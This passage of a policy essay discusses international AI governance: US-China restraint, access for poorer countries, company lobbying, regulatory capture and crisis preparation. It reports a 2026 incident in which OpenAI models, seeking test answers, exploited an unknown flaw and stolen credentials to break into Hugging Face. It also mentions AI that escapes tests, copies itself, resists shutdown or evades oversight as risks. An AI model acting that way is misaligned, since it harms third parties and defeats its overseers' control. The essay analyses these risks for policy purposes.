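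Secrecy makes restraint between governments harder too. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' confidential parameters and training. Engineers are working on checks that reveal less. Wilkinson and colleagues also think the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. This is mistaken for loss of control, because no American law can make a Chinese laboratory safe.

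AI's military value also gives generals a reason to care about control, because they need weapons that obey commands. An agent that breaks out of its test environment to finish a task would make a poor weapon. Rival armies could therefore accept rules against systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off, while still using AI for espionage and targeting. Such rules would not restrict autonomous weapons that work as intended.

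### How large is the danger?

Whether a government sees a prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust depends on how likely it thinks catastrophe is, and informed people disagree widely about that. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to TheWrap. He thinks the risk from present models is low but worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. David Sacks, an investor, Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

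Hubinger's figure covers all causes over ten years, so it can't be used in the table without adjustment as the risk from one state's racing. Still, a government that believed him would probably be above the 4% threshold, while one that believed Sacks would be below it. Abraham and colleagues stress that both countries must believe the danger outweighs the prize, and each must know that the other believes it. A government worried about the danger would still expect an unworried rival to race.

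Wagman thinks the two governments can disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI as long as they agree about catastrophic risks. Neither benefits if AI systems copy themselves, evade oversight or speed up the development of their own successors beyond anyone's control. She would therefore start with warning signs that both governments agree on.

Evidence has already changed some minds. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Employees across the industry publicly asked for help within days of the disclosure.

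### Access before safety

Many poorer countries have more immediate concerns than AI safety, which helps explain why governments put capacity-building ahead of safety in the UN's consultation. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that developing countries mostly lack frontier AI and depend on the United States or China for it, so they prioritize infrastructure, data and computing power. Middle powers that worry about losing access are also less willing to accept strict rules.

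These priorities are reasonable. Tanner and colleagues note that 2.2 billion people are still offline. A health minister with too few doctors can see how an AI system might help next year, while the danger of losing control comes mainly from laboratories the minister has no power over. Safety rules written by the countries that already have the technology can also look like an excuse to keep it from others.

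American policy has given this suspicion some support. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls. Participants in the July discussion said many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about future access, and that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or more expensive.

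Open-weight models make the conflict worse. The same participants suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing such models than through diplomacy. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its user, which is a great advantage for a hospital in Nairobi but also why Russell fears such models, since the user could be a terrorist. A ban on the most dangerous ones would deprive poorer countries of a real benefit, and they will want compensation.

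A fair exchange would guarantee countries supervised access to strong models for as long as they kept to the safety rules. António Guterres asked in Geneva for developing countries to have locked-in access, which comes close to this. The guarantee would have to bind the supplying state, because a company's promise would not stop its government from cutting off the service, as the 2026 suspensions showed.

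Some spending serves both aims. An engineer in Kenya who learns to test models can help local hospitals choose one and can also tell the government when a company's claims are false. The split matters less for limits on frontier training than for UN votes, because most of the computing power is in the United States and China. Poorer states can delay a universal treaty, but they can't prevent those two countries from making their own agreement.

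### The companies' two positions

Russell said in January that AI companies call on governments to regulate while their lobbyists try to "eviscerate the European AI Act". By his account, American politicians in both parties took AI safety seriously before the 2024 election, until venture capitalists pushed for deregulation through Donald Trump. He contrasted his association's resources with the "20 trillion dollars of capital" behind the technology companies.

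Lobbying affected US AI policy in 2026. In May, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, although much of his own movement favoured regulation (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The order he signed on 2 June set the period of voluntary access before release at 30 days, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*).

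Money also goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had $31 million left in mid-2026 after passing $20 million to affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. It says it supports "a strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework", which could mean serious rules or weak federal rules that override stricter state ones. More than 170 Democratic organisers and campaign staff asked their party's leaders to refuse its money.

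In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Nolan, a laboratory that slowed alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want an outsider to hold everyone to the same rules.

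In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed action within companies, then between companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Russell had long said that company heads would accept restraint if it applied to everyone, and several had now said something similar in public.

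Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned the idea into principles for American legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies with access like that of employees
- a speed limit must prevent AI from fully taking over the design of its successors
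- government must be able to pace the frontier

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland objects that the plan relies almost entirely on American law and rarely mentions international coordination. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. A short pause is a better signal than a speech because the leader gives up some of its lead. But it would be very hard to persuade a president to pause if he thinks that whoever wins the race wins everything.

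### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks repeatedly accused Amodei of it, saying that Anthropic used fear of AI to get the government to act in its favour. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and to ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred product liability to government approval.

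Critics who want more regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting a company like Anthropic decide how fast everyone develops AI, when it was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares and telling investors of a $30 trillion market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to handle complicated certification, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

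Sacks's alternative would not solve the problem. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, so the employees asked for rules that apply to everyone. Liability, which Russell also supports, would help with ordinary harm, but an American court would have trouble collecting damages from a laboratory in China.

A rule can benefit a company and also make people safer, so a company's motive for proposing it doesn't settle whether the rule is good. Asking whom the rule would restrict is more useful. Evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on self-improving AI would mainly restrict the leading developers, including Anthropic, while certification for every developer would mainly restrict their smaller rivals. Legislators could reduce the risk of favoring the leading companies by exempting small developers and having public officials, not companies, write the tests.

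The international side of capture is harder to fix. Krasodomski of the think tank Chatham House accepts that Anthropic's warning deserves attention, but says it should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing (Krasodomski, 2026, *Is AI really getting out of control?*). Anthropic has asked for slower development of frontier AI and for tighter limits on China's access to chips. Each request has its own justification, but together they could look to Beijing like a plan to stop the race while America is ahead, which is the deal Salib expects China to refuse. American officials who want an agreement will therefore have to decide which chip restrictions they would relax in exchange for Chinese limits on AI development.

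### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that any of this will persuade governments in normal times. They call binding coordination "close to impossible" at present and think it may take a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would block them. After the financial crash of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on the stricter Basel III rules for banks. After the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, they strengthened their national cyber authorities.

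They also cite the world's disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning. In the cases they discuss, crises led to better rules when institutions and expertise were already in place. They therefore want governments to prepare now by drafting treaties with red lines already agreed, giving AI safety institutes the authority to act in an emergency, and opening private channels between rivals.

Their diagnosis, published in March 2026, may have been too gloomy. By the end of the year, without a disaster on the scale of the financial crash, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, and the heads of leading companies had called for a slower pace. But the break-in at Hugging Face had helped to change the companies' position, which suggests that smaller incidents can also help to prompt cooperation.

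A large crisis could also make agreement harder. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese banks, Beijing might treat it as an attack and speed up its own military programme. Even a crisis that made agreement easier would leave a lot of work to do. Regulators published the Basel III banking rules in December 2010, more than two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and gave banks until 2019 to comply in full.
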